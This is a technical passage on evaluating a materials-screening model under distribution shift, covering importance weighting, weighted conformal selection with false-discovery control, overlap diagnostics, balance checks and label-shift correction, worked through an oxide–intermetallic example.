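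This method needs only ordinary software and can handle many features, but it depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. A good AUC does not guarantee that, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the classifier gave intermetallics a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.968, their weight would be 9.8, and at 0.95 it would be 3.8. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) warns that classifier weights become extreme where the deployment population has many cases of a kind that is rare in the labelled data. The evaluator should also score each test case with a classifier that was not trained on it, because a flexible classifier can memorise which cases came from the test sample and give them weights that are too low.

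**Kernel mean matching** avoids estimating probabilities. It looks for weights that make the average features of the weighted test sample match those of the deployment list. Write φ(x) for a list of features, x_i for the n test inputs and z_j for the m deployment inputs. The method minimises

‖ (1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ φ(z_j) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and |(1/n) Σ w_i − 1| ≤ ε.

If φ(x) contained only the cell volume, this would only match the two average volumes. Kimura and Hino point out that matching a finite number of averages need not recover the true ratio, even with unlimited data. The method therefore uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between two cases that corresponds to an infinitely long list of features. The evaluator does not have to write out this list, because the objective depends only on the similarities between pairs of cases.

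The limit B keeps any one case from dominating the estimate, and is the main reason to choose this method when there are many features. But if B were 5 in the running example, intermetallics could not get the weight of 6 that they need, and the estimate would be too favourable. The method also produces weights only for the test cases, not a function that can weight new compounds, so the evaluator has no straightforward way to choose B or the kernel by checking the weights on held-out cases.

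**Direct ratio fitting** does produce such a function. The evaluator chooses a flexible form r(x) for the ratio, often a sum of bell curves centred on deployment cases, and fits it without estimating either distribution separately. KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) makes r(x) p_test(x) as close as possible to p_dep(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The part of the divergence that depends on r is the average of −log r(x) over deployment, so the method maximises

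(1/m) Σ log r(z_j), subject to (1/n) Σ r(x_i) = 1 and r(x) ≥ 0.

Least-squares importance fitting instead minimises the average squared difference between r(x) and the true ratio over the test population. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square and dropping the term that does not involve r leaves an objective that the evaluator can calculate:

(1/2n) Σ r(x_i)² − (1/m) Σ r(z_j).

The version called uLSIF adds a penalty on large coefficients and drops the requirement that they be non-negative. The evaluator then solves one set of linear equations and sets any negative results to zero. This is fast enough to repeat for many settings. KLIEP needs an iterative search, but its weights are never negative and average 1 over the test sample. With either method, the evaluator can choose the width of the bell curves by calculating the objective on held-out cases.

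If material class is the only input, all of these methods give weights of 0.444 and 6, apart from the effects of penalties and limits. With many features, they can disagree. For a few meaningful groups, other methods are unlikely to improve on weights computed from known shares. With dozens of features, a domain classifier with well-calibrated probabilities is a reasonable first choice. If uLSIF or kernel mean matching then gives a very different answer, the evaluator has reason to distrust both answers.

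No method does well when the two populations are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe a partial remedy that Rhodes and colleagues proposed in 2020. Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two populations, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. Each of these ratios is easier to estimate than the single ratio between the two original populations.

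The choice of features often matters more than the choice of method. Leaving out a feature that affects the errors and differs between the populations biases the estimate. A feature that differs but has nothing to do with the errors only makes the weights more uneven. For example, if the test and deployment files mostly round cell volumes differently, a classifier will put nearly all the weight on the few test cases rounded like the deployment ones, and the effective sample size will fall sharply. Evaluators should therefore clean up differences in format first, then choose features that could plausibly affect the screener's errors.

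### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Developers can also use the weights to choose between models before they have a finished screener. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Kimura and Hino credit to Sugiyama and colleagues (2007), is ordinary cross-validation with a weight on each held-out loss. In the leave-one-out version, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(x_j) ℓ(h_−j(x_j), y_j),

where h_−j is the model trained on every labelled case except case j. The estimate is unbiased for the deployment error of a model trained on n − 1 cases, which is normally almost the same as that of a model trained on all n. The same argument works when the developer holds out a tenth of the data at a time.

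Weighting the test cases can change which model scores higher. Suppose that model A is right on 95% of held-out oxides and 70% of held-out intermetallics, and model B is right on 92% and 80%. In ordinary cross-validation, A scores 92.5% and B scores 90.8%. With weights of 0.444 for oxides and 6 for intermetallics, A scores 80% and B scores 84.8%, so B is the better model for this laboratory.

Weighted cross-validation does not replace leaving out whole families, because a family that is missing from the database has no cases to weight.

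Kimura and Hino also mention a less encouraging result from Kouw and Loog (2016), who found in experiments that weighted estimates consistently fell below the true error. Skewed weights could produce this pattern even when the estimator is unbiased. Suppose a difficult kind of compound makes up 0.5% of the database and 20% of the pool, which gives it a weight of 40. A sample of 100 cases will contain none of these compounds about 61% of the time, and the plain estimate will then omit a fifth of the pool. Occasional samples with two or three of them will give estimates that are far too high, so the average over many samples is right. An evaluator with only one sample will usually get an error rate that is too low.

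### From error rates to shortlists

A laboratory that plans to pay for follow-up work needs to decide how long its shortlist should be. It might accept one false hit in five. It can choose a shortlist that meets such a limit using conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled cases to calibrate any model's predictions.

Conformal prediction usually gives each case a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how weighting the labelled cases by the ratio of the two distributions preserves this guarantee under covariate shift. Laghuvarapu and colleagues computed the weights with kernel mean matching and report that, compared with existing methods, this cut the gap between target and actual coverage by more than half on molecular benchmarks. They also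 prove an upper bound on the gap. The bound shrinks as the match between the two populations improves and as the effective sample size grows, but it is loose. At an effective sample size of 265 and 95% confidence, it allows a gap of about 38 percentage points even if the match is perfect.

A guarantee that holds on average over all candidates can fail badly for the few that a laboratory selects. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, showed this on a public dataset of 41,127 molecules tested for activity against HIV, about 3% of them active. They built prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected every molecule whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and more than 35% were inactive even with 99% coverage. The sets met their coverage targets because the great majority contained both outcomes and so could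 not be wrong.

### Selecting with weighted p-values

Jin and Candès instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the selected candidates. Their 2022 method assumes that the labelled cases and the candidates come from the same population. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) extends the method to covariate shift.

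The method needs n labelled cases that the model did not train on, m candidates, and a limit q on the false discovery rate. Let s(x) be the model's score, with higher scores for more promising candidates. In the version that Jin and Candès recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, candidate j gets the p-value

p_j = [ Σ w(x_i) × 1{case i is not a hit and s(x_i) > s(x_j)} + w(x_j) ] / [ Σ w(x_i) + w(x_j) ].

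The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. p_j is roughly the share of the deployment population made up of non-hits that score higher than candidate j. Adding the candidate's own weight makes the estimate slightly cautious.

The simplest way to turn p-values into a shortlist is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
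2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Select the first k candidates.

Multiplying the k-th p-value by m estimates how many non-hits in the pool score above the k-th candidate. Dividing that number by k estimates the share of false hits on a shortlist of length k, and the procedure picks the longest shortlist for which this estimate is at most q.

In the running example, the screener's cut-off selects 20% of each material class, or 1,000 of the 5,000 candidates. In the test sample, 27 unstable oxides and 10 unstable intermetallics score above the cut-off. Without weights, a candidate at the cut-off has a p-value of 38 / 1,001 = 0.038. That is below 0.2 × 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.04, so with a limit of 20% the laboratory would select all 1,000. With weights, an intermetallic at the cut-off has a p-value of

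(0.444 × 27 + 6 × 10 + 6) / 1,006 = 0.078,

which is too high, and the laboratory would have to use a stricter cut-off. The weighted answer is the right one, since the expected number of unstable compounds among the 1,000 is 360.

The formula also sets a minimum length for any shortlist that includes an intermetallic. An intermetallic's p-value cannot be below 6 / 1,006, or about 0.006, even if no unstable test case scores higher. With a limit of 20% and 5,000 candidates, the minimum is therefore 150 compounds. A laboratory that can run only 50 calculations would need more labelled intermetallics, fewer candidates or a higher limit.

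### A guarantee for finite samples

The p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same labelled cases. Without weights, if one p-value is small because few labelled non-hits happened to get high scores, the others tend to be small too. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q under this kind of dependence. With weights, a p-value can also be small because the labelled cases happened to have small weights, and other p-values may then be larger. Jin and Candès constructed an example in which weighted p-values do not have the kind of dependence described above. They proved that, if the weights are bounded, the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q as the number of labelled cases grows without bound, and it did so in all their experiments.

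For a guarantee that holds with any number of cases, they propose **weighted conformalized selection**:

1. Calculate p_j for every candidate, as above.
2. For each candidate j in turn, set its p-value to 0 and recalculate the p-value of every other candidate. In the recalculation, replace the other candidate's own weight with w(x_j), and count w(x_j) in the numerator only if candidate j has the higher score.
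3. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to this altered list. If it selects r_j candidates, keep candidate j only if p_j ≤ q r_j / m.
4. Draw one random number ξ between 0 and 1. Find the largest r for which at least r of the remaining candidates have ξ r_j ≤ r, and select those candidates.

The last step removes candidates whose thresholds came from shortlists much longer than the final one. Jin and Candès also give a version with a separate random number for each candidate and one without randomness. They recommend the random versions because the version without randomness selected nobody in simulations with 250 labelled cases and 100 candidates. With many labelled cases, the version with a single random number almost always gives the same result as the simple procedure.

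The guarantee does not require the model to be accurate, and a poor model will just produce a short or empty shortlist. It does require the following:

- The shift is a covariate shift, and the weights are correct.
- The labelled cases are independent draws from one population and the candidates are independent draws from the other.
- The model trained on separate data, and nobody used the labelled cases to decide what counts as a hit.

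Jin and Candès prove a weaker limit for estimated weights. Let γ be the largest factor by which any estimated weight is too high or too low. When there are many candidates, the false discovery rate is at most about γ² × q. If some weights could be off by a factor of 1.5, a nominal limit of 20% guarantees only that the rate is at most about 45%. The proof also requires the evaluator to set aside some labelled cases and some candidates for estimating the weights, and to leave them out of the selection.

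The limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so a single shortlist can have a larger share of false hits. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power (2025)* notes that weighted p-values are also conservative, which can reduce the number of hits found. It proposes choosing the selection rule to find as many hits as possible within the error limit, and first develops this approach for known weights.

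### Results on drug data

The clearest figures are for the unweighted method, which Jin and Candès tested on the HIV dataset in their 2022 paper. They split the dataset at random 100 times, each time using 60% to train a small neural network, 20% to calculate p-values and 20% (about 8,200 molecules) as candidates.

| Limit on false hits | Average share of false hits | Share of active molecules found | Average length of shortlist |
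|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

The method's error rate was just under the limit each time. But meeting a strict limit with this network meant missing most of the active molecules, more than nine in ten at the 10% limit. A laboratory that can cheaply retest its shortlist might prefer the 50% limit, where about half the shortlisted molecules would still be active, compared with about one in thirty chosen at random.

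In their 2023 paper, Jin and Candès tested the weighted method on the same dataset with an artificial shift. They trained a network on 40% of the molecules, then made the molecules it scored highly more likely to enter the labelled set, much as chemists might test promising compounds first. Over 200 runs with limits of 10%, 20% and 50%, every version of the method kept the average share of false hits at or below the limit, apart from random fluctuation.

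They ran a second test on 30,060 pairs of a drug and a target protein, with 5,000 pairs as candidates. A hit was a pair that bound more strongly than 80% of the training pairs with the same protein (they also tried 70%). All the versions again met the limits. The recommended score stayed just within them and found many more hits than a score based on the difference between actual and predicted binding strength.

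These tests support the theory, but they were easier than most real searches. Jin and Candès designed the selection themselves, so they knew the weights exactly. The shift in the HIV test was also probably mild. If the network's scores lay between 0 and 1 and averaged about 0.03, the chance of entering the labelled set ranged from about 49% to 72%. The largest weight would then be about 1.5 times the smallest, compared with 13.5 times in the running example. Every method in the HIV comparison used the weights, so the results do not show how many more false hits an unweighted shortlist would have contained.

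Tests on industrial data have so far mainly used the unweighted method. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied it to 15 datasets from the pharmaceutical company Merck in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*. They reported that it controlled false selections and found more good compounds than an earlier method. Merck released each dataset with a training set and a later test set, but Bai and colleagues used only the training sets because they needed the true activity of every molecule. Their study therefore did not measure how well the limit on false selections holds for compounds made later.

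## Checking whether the weights can be trusted

Jin and Candès did not have to estimate the weights in their tests, but a laboratory usually does. The weighting formulas produce an accuracy and a standard error no matter how bad the weights are. A low effective sample size indicates that the weights are uneven, but it does not reveal whether the test sample lacks a whole class of compounds or whether the weights ignore a feature that affects the errors.

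### Compounds missing from the test sample

Suppose nitrides make up 10% of the invented laboratory's pool but are absent from the test sample, and the other 90% of the pool keeps its 40:60 mix of oxides and intermetallics. The self-normalised estimate is still 80% because it covers only the classes the evaluator tested, and better weights won't change that. Adil and Błasiok (2025) point out in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* that if two populations have no inputs in common, nobody can estimate the deployment average, even if they know both distributions exactly.

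The existing labels do set limits. The pool is now 36% oxides, 54% intermetallics and 10% nitrides, and the screener could be wrong on every nitride or right on every one. Its accuracy is therefore at least

0.36 × 95% + 0.54 × 70% + 0.10 × 0% = 72%

and at most 82%. Sampling error in the tested classes widens the range to about 67% to 87%. An evaluator can narrow the bounds by assuming something about nitrides. If the screener's accuracy never fell below 50% when its developers held out other families, and the evaluator is willing to assume the same here, the lower bound of 72% rises to 77%.

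The other option is to restrict the claim and report 80% for oxides and intermetallics and nothing for nitrides. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, discuss the same practice in causal studies, where researchers "trim" cases that have no counterpart in the other group. They warn that trimming generally changes the quantity the study estimates. A laboratory that trims nitrides from its evaluation should not rely on the 80% when it screens nitrides.

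The bounds on a shortlist's precision depend on how many nitrides it contains, which the laboratory can count. The weighted precision on the tested classes was 64%. If the screener selects 20% of the nitrides, as it does in the other classes, nitrides make up 100 of its 1,000 selections and the overall precision is between 58% and 68%. If it selects half of the nitrides, the overall precision is between 50% and 72%.

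When the classes have names, the evaluator can find any that are missing from the test sample by counting. A second check is whether the weights average 1. In this pool each oxide gets a weight of 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4 and each intermetallic 0.54 / 0.10 = 5.4, so the average over the test sample is 0.9, and the shortfall of 0.1 equals the nitrides' share of the pool. This second check doesn't work for methods that force the weights to average 1, such as KLIEP.

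Gaps are harder to find when features are continuous. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes King and Zeng's check of whether each case in one group lies inside the convex hull of the other group, meaning that its features are a weighted average of features found there. (This hull is geometric and unrelated to energies.) An evaluator needs to check only that the deployment cases lie inside the hull of the test cases, because kinds of compounds found only in the test sample get a weight of 0. The check becomes very hard to pass with more than a few features. It can also miss a gap in the middle of the test sample, since a compound between two distant clusters of test compounds still lies inside the hull.

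### A few cases with most of the weight

Even if every kind of compound has some chance of entering the test sample, the weights may be too uneven to use. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, relate the unevenness to a measure of the distance between the two populations. The weights average 1 over the test population, and their second moment is

D = E_test[w²] = Σ p_dep(x)² / p_test(x),

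so their variance is D − 1. (D is the exponential of the second-order Rényi divergence.) The effective sample size is roughly n / D. In the running example D is 3.78, which reduces 1,000 cases to 265.

If the features are independent, their joint D is the product of their individual Ds, so small differences in many features can produce a large D. Suppose each feature has a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in both populations, and the two means differ by 0.5. Then D is exp(0.25) = 1.28 for one feature, and the effective fraction of the sample is exp(−0.25d) for d features. The table also gives the AUC of the best possible domain classifier.

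| Features | Best AUC | Effective fraction | Effective size of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 78% | 779 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 29% | 287 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 8% | 82 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | about 1 in 70 billion | practically none |

Trezza and Chiavazzo's classifier separated SuperCon from the Materials Project with an AUC of about 0.99. In this bell-curve model, reweighting at that AUC would leave about one effective case for every 50,000 in the data. The figure is rough, because real chemical features are neither independent nor bell-shaped, but reweighting SuperCon to represent the Materials Project looks hopeless.

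The effective sample size calculated from real data can also be too high. It never falls below 1, and if the sample contains none of the rare cases that should get huge weights, the remaining weights look fairly even.

A difference in spread can make the weights less reliable than a difference in means does. For normal distributions, Cortes and colleagues show that the variance of the weights is infinite unless the test sample's standard deviation is more than about 71% of the deployment population's. In one of their examples, where the means are equal but the deployment population is ten times as spread out, the largest weight grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so adding more cases does not reduce its influence. A test sample of conventional compounds is therefore a poor basis for estimating performance on a very varied pool, though the reverse can work.

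When test and deployment cases are mixed in equal numbers, the weights stay within limits if every input's probability of having come from deployment is between η and 1 − η, for some η above 0. With η = 0.1, all weights are between 1/9 and 9, and D'Amour and colleagues proved that no domain classifier can then be right more than 90% of the time. It follows that if a classifier is right 97% of the time, η is at most 0.03, so the weights cannot all lie strictly between 1/32 and 32. D'Amour and colleagues also proved a limit on how much data can remain after trimming. If the best classifier is right 99% of the time, at most (1 − 0.99) / 0.1 = 10% of the combined cases have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

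With many features, this kind of overlap requires the populations to be nearly the same on average. For η = 0.1 and uncorrelated features, the difference in means, averaged across features, can be at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.08 with 1,000. The requirement is looser when the features are strongly correlated. That may help in materials science, where many of the features that researchers calculate from a chemical formula are correlated, so 145 of them may behave like far fewer.

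### Clipping and its alternatives

The usual treatment for large weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit B with B. This makes the estimate steadier but biased, because it reduces the influence of the compounds that the test sample most underrepresents. In the running example, a limit of 3 lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.1 percentage points but adds a bias of 4.3 points, raising the estimated accuracy from 80% to 84.3%.

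Trying several limits shows how much the estimate depends on the heaviest cases. Here it is 86.7% with a limit of 2, 84.3% with 3, 82.5% with 4 and 80% with no limit. This steady fall is a reason to be wary of clipping. Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to be less useful when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. In their experiment on training a classifier, clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. So before clipping, a chemist should look at the heaviest test cases. If they are typical of the pool, the weights are probably right and the laboratory needs more cases like them.

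Adil and Błasiok analyse a harsher rule, which drops every case with an estimated weight above a threshold B. They prove that the estimate is still accurate if few deployment cases have such weights and the evaluator has estimated the two distributions well enough. Their guarantee requires a number of labelled cases that grows as (B/ε)², where ε is the acceptable error, so doubling the threshold quadruples the number required. In the running example, a threshold of 5 would drop every intermetallic. Intermetallics make up 60% of the pool, which is too much to drop for the guarantee to be of any use.

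Another approach is to apply the weights to a smaller quantity. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, observe that when two populations differ greatly, most weights shrink towards zero and a few become huge, even if the evaluator knows the true ratio. Their method, applied to a screener's losses, begins with a model g(x) that predicts the loss from the input. The estimate is then

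R̂ = (1/m) Σ g(z_j) + (1/n) Σ w(x_i) [ ℓ_i − g(x_i) ].

The first sum is the average predicted loss over the m deployment candidates, and the second uses the n labelled cases to correct the predictions. Large weights now multiply only the prediction errors, which helps a lot if the losses are predictable. It hardly helps in the running example. Even if g gave the true error rate of each class, the standard error would fall only from 2.84 to 2.76 points, because knowing that a compound is an intermetallic isn't enough to predict whether the screener will be wrong about it. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses a similar correction when estimating calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because a few heavily weighted cases can greatly inflate that estimate.

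Much of the theory assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the evaluator knows it exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, make neither assumption. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the relative ratio φ(x) = p_dep(x) / [(1 − α) p_test(x) + α p_dep(x)] for some α between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 1/α.
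2. Cap the estimate slightly below 1/α.
3. Convert it back to a weight, w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ).

The relative ratio is smoother and easier to estimate, but the conversion magnifies errors in the largest weights. With α = 0.5, a φ of 1.98 gives a weight of 99, and a φ of 1.99 gives 199. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimate's error that shrinks towards zero as the unlabelled data grow, if the weights have a finite moment of some order above 4. They also find that the method needs many more unlabelled cases than labelled ones to work at its best, and acknowledge that the capping leaves some bias. The paper is purely theoretical and concerns training a regression model. Estimating a huge weight more accurately does not make it smaller, so an evaluator's effective sample size may remain small.

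### Weights based on too coarse a description

Weights can appear sound and still produce a wrong estimate. In the running example, the weights depend only on material class. Suppose that 80 of the 100 tested intermetallics contain two elements and that the screener is right on 60 of them (75%). The other 20 contain three or more elements, and the screener is right on 10 of them (50%). In the pool, 80% of the intermetallics contain three or more elements. The screener's accuracy on the pool's intermetallics is then 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%, and its overall accuracy on the pool is 71%. The weighted estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 86% that excludes the true accuracy.

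The evaluator can correct this by weighting the more complex intermetallics separately. They make up 48% of the pool and 2% of the test sample, so each gets a weight of 24, while each two-element intermetallic gets 1.5.

| | Weights by class | Weights by class and complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| Effective sample size | 265 | 84 |
| Standard error | 2.8 points | 5.9 points |

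The new estimate is right but much less precise, since 20 compounds now carry 48% of the weight.

D'Amour and colleagues describe this dilemma in causal research. Their counterpart to covariate shift is the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded features, a case's group is unrelated to its potential outcomes. Recording more features usually makes this assumption more plausible, because fewer relevant differences remain hidden. But it also makes the group easier to predict, and overlap fails when the features predict the group too well. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents the same tension as a basic difficulty of observational studies.

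The best compromise is usually to describe the compounds by a few features that strongly affect the screener's errors. D'Amour and colleagues note that if some summary of the features captures everything relevant to the outcome, only the summary needs to overlap. An evaluator could therefore train a model on the test cases to predict the screener's errors, and base the weights on its predictions. But such a model can't learn the effect of a feature that hardly varies in the test sample. With only 20 complex intermetallics among 1,000 cases, it could easily miss the effect of complexity.

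### Balance checks

A balance check compares the weighted test sample with the deployment list, feature by feature. It should include features the evaluator did not use to make the weights. With weights by class, intermetallics make up 60% of the weighted sample, which matches the deployment list. But complex intermetallics make up 12% of the sample, compared with 48% of the list.

An evaluator can judge whether an imbalance matters by multiplying it by the feature's effect on accuracy. Here two-element intermetallics make up 48% of the weighted sample but 12% of the pool, an excess of 36 percentage points. The screener's accuracy is 25 points higher on them than on the complex ones, so the imbalance accounts for the full error in the estimate, 0.36 × 25 = 9 points. An evaluator who can tolerate an error of 1 point from this source can accept an imbalance of up to 4 percentage points.

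Two datasets can have matching averages and still differ in other ways. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, suggests also comparing squares of features, products of pairs of features, the share of cases in important regions, and the model's learned features.

Choi also provides a formal test for candidates that arrive over time, for instance from a crystal generator. An ordinary significance test is a poor tool for this, because a small sample can fail to reveal a large imbalance, and an evaluator who checks after every new candidate may stop at a lucky moment. Choi's procedure puts the burden of proof on balance:

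1. Before seeing the new candidates, fix the weights, the features to compare and a tolerance for each feature.
2. After each new candidate, calculate an interval for the deployment average of each feature. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true averages at every step.
3. Confirm balance once every interval lies entirely within the tolerance around the weighted test average.

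If the weights are out of tolerance on any chosen feature, the chance of ever confirming balance is at most δ, however often the evaluator looks. The guarantee needs a lot of data. For m features with values between 0 and 1, the simplest intervals after n candidates extend √( ln(mπ²n² / 3δ) / 2n ) on either side of the average. With three features, a tolerance of 4 points and δ = 5%, the evaluator needs about 7,200 candidates even if the averages match perfectly. (A laboratory with a complete list can calculate the deployment averages directly.)

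The weighted test average is uncertain too. With the finer weights in the running example, the share of complex intermetallics has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so its 95% interval is about 22 points wide. Choi's procedure cannot confirm balance when this interval is wider than twice the tolerance, here 8 points. The weights may still be right, but 20 complex intermetallics are too few to confirm them. Widening the tolerance to allow for this uncertainty would be a serious mistake. In a simulation where the weights were out of tolerance, doing so wrongly confirmed balance in 37.6% of 4,000 runs, while the correct, narrower limits never did.

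Whether weights pass the test can depend heavily on which features it uses. In another of Choi's simulations, weights that corrected only 5 of 20 features passed in all 500 runs when the test used those five, and in none when it used all 20. Partly correct weights may also help little. In a simulation of prediction sets with a 90% coverage target, coverage was 81.4% without weights, 83.8% with weights that corrected half of the shift, and 90.2% with the right weights.

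### Differences that nobody recorded

A balance check can't include a feature that is missing from the files, and it never uses the outcomes, so it can't show how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to change the laboratory's decision. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh proposed a sensitivity analysis that addresses this question. Causal researchers have software for similar analyses, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* recommends Rosenbaum's tutorial on two R packages for matched studies.

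A simple version can be done on a calculator. Let Γ be the largest factor by which the odds of an error could differ between the pool and the test sample for compounds of the same recorded class. The tested intermetallics have error odds of 30 to 70 (an error rate of 30%). With Γ = 2, the odds in the pool could be as high as 60 to 70 (46%) or as low as 15 to 70 (18%). Doing the same for oxides and combining the classes gives the range of possible accuracies.

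| Γ | Accuracy in the pool |
|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift holds) | 80% |
| 1.5 | 74% to 85% |
| 2 | 68% to 88% |
| 3 | 61% to 92% |

If the laboratory needs an accuracy of at least 75%, it can safely use the screener only if Γ is below about 1.4. Accounting for sampling error lowers this limit.

The laboratory can use the features it did record to choose a plausible Γ. When the weights left out the number of elements, the true error odds for the pool's intermetallics were 45 to 55, about 1.9 times those in the test sample. If an unrecorded feature, such as crystal structure in a file that lists only formulas, could matter as much, the laboratory should allow for a Γ of about 2 and cannot count on 75%.

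## When the outcome influenced which cases were recorded

Weighting cases by their inputs cannot correct for bias in a database if people chose which cases to record based on the outcomes. Suppose that 20% of attempts to make a new compound succeed, and that chemists publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, they publish 180 successes and 80 failures, so 69% of the published attempts are successes. The odds of success are 1 to 4 among all attempts and 9 to 4 among published ones. The odds are nine times as high in the published data because chemists are nine times as likely to publish a success as a failure.

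If publication depends only on the outcome, the odds are nine times too high for every kind of compound, so changing the mix of compounds doesn't correct the error. An evaluator who knows the ratio of the two publication rates can divide the odds by that ratio, but the ratio has to come from outside the database.

### Precision depends on prevalence

Under this kind of label shift, a screener's recall and its false-positive rate (the share of non-hits that it selects) carry over from the database to the pool, but its precision does not. For a screener with recall r and false-positive rate f, in a pool with prevalence π,

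precision = rπ / [ rπ + f(1 − π) ].

The table gives the results for a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The top row uses the prevalence in the published data above.

| Prevalence | Share selected | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 64% | 98% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% | 94% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% | 95% |

Accuracy rises slightly down the table while precision falls sharply, because most cases in a pool with few hits are easy rejections. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies measured at different prevalences is generally not meaningful. At a prevalence of 1%, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Finding every hit would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

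A screener's probabilities need the same kind of adjustment. If the prevalence was π₀ in the database and is π in the pool, Flores and colleagues use Bayes' rule to correct each score, which in terms of odds is

odds in the pool = odds in the database × [ π / (1 − π) ] / [ π₀ / (1 − π₀) ].

Suppose a screener trained on the published data gives a compound a 90% chance of being a hit, which is odds of 9 in the database. In a pool where one compound in a hundred is a hit, the compound's odds are 9 × (1/99) / 2.25 = 0.04, or a chance of about 4%. The correction works only if the original scores were accurate probabilities for the database. It also leaves the ranking unchanged, so a laboratory that can run only 500 calculations would run the same 500 and expect fewer hits from them.

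### Estimating prevalence from the share selected

A laboratory rarely knows the prevalence in its pool, but it can count how many candidates the screener selects. Under label shift, the share selected is

q = rπ + f(1 − π), so π = (q − f) / (r − f).

If the screener selects 5.85% of the pool, the estimated prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%. The laboratory can then estimate the screener's precision as 15% without any new labels.

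Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this calculation to any number of outcomes. They credit epidemiologists with an earlier form of it, from a 1966 paper on screening tests. Their method uses the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of labelled cases that the screener puts in class i and that really belong to class j. Let μ_i be the share of the pool that the screener puts in class i, and let w_j be the frequency of outcome j in the pool divided by its frequency in the labelled data. A fixed screener treats cases with the same outcome alike in both populations, so

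μ_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j, or μ = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ.

With equal numbers of hits and non-hits in the labelled data, the example becomes

0.45 w_hit + 0.025 w_non-hit = 0.0585

0.05 w_hit + 0.475 w_non-hit = 0.9415

The solution is w_hit = 0.02 and w_non-hit = 1.98. These importance weights depend on the outcome instead of the input, and the evaluator can use them in the weighted averages described earlier.

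The method requires label shift, a matrix that has an inverse, and labelled data that include every outcome found in the pool. It doesn't require the screener to be accurate or well calibrated. With two outcomes, the matrix has an inverse if recall differs from the false-positive rate. If they are equal, the screener selects the same share of every pool, so that share gives no information about prevalence.

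### When the inversion is unreliable

A matrix can have an inverse and still be useless in practice. With a recall of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of 1 percentage point in the share selected becomes an error of 10 points in the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound on the squared error of the weights, which is proportional to

(1 / σ²) × ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m ),

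for n labelled cases, m pool cases and k outcomes. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is close to zero when the screener can barely distinguish some of the outcomes. It is also small when an outcome is rare in the labelled data. Even for a perfect screener, σ equals the frequency of the rarest outcome. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend equal numbers of each outcome in the labelled data when the evaluator can choose them. If σ falls below a preset limit, their algorithm abandons the correction and gives every case a weight of 1.

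Low prevalence is hard to estimate even with a good screener. Suppose the evaluator measured the 5% false-positive rate on 1,000 non-hits. Its standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which alone gives the prevalence estimate a standard error of 0.8 points. The 95% interval around 1% then runs from below zero to about 2.6%, so the pool might contain no hits. If the measured false-positive rate had been 6%, the estimated prevalence would have been negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero when they retrain a model, but an evaluator who gets a negative estimate should treat it as a sign that the data cannot determine the prevalence.

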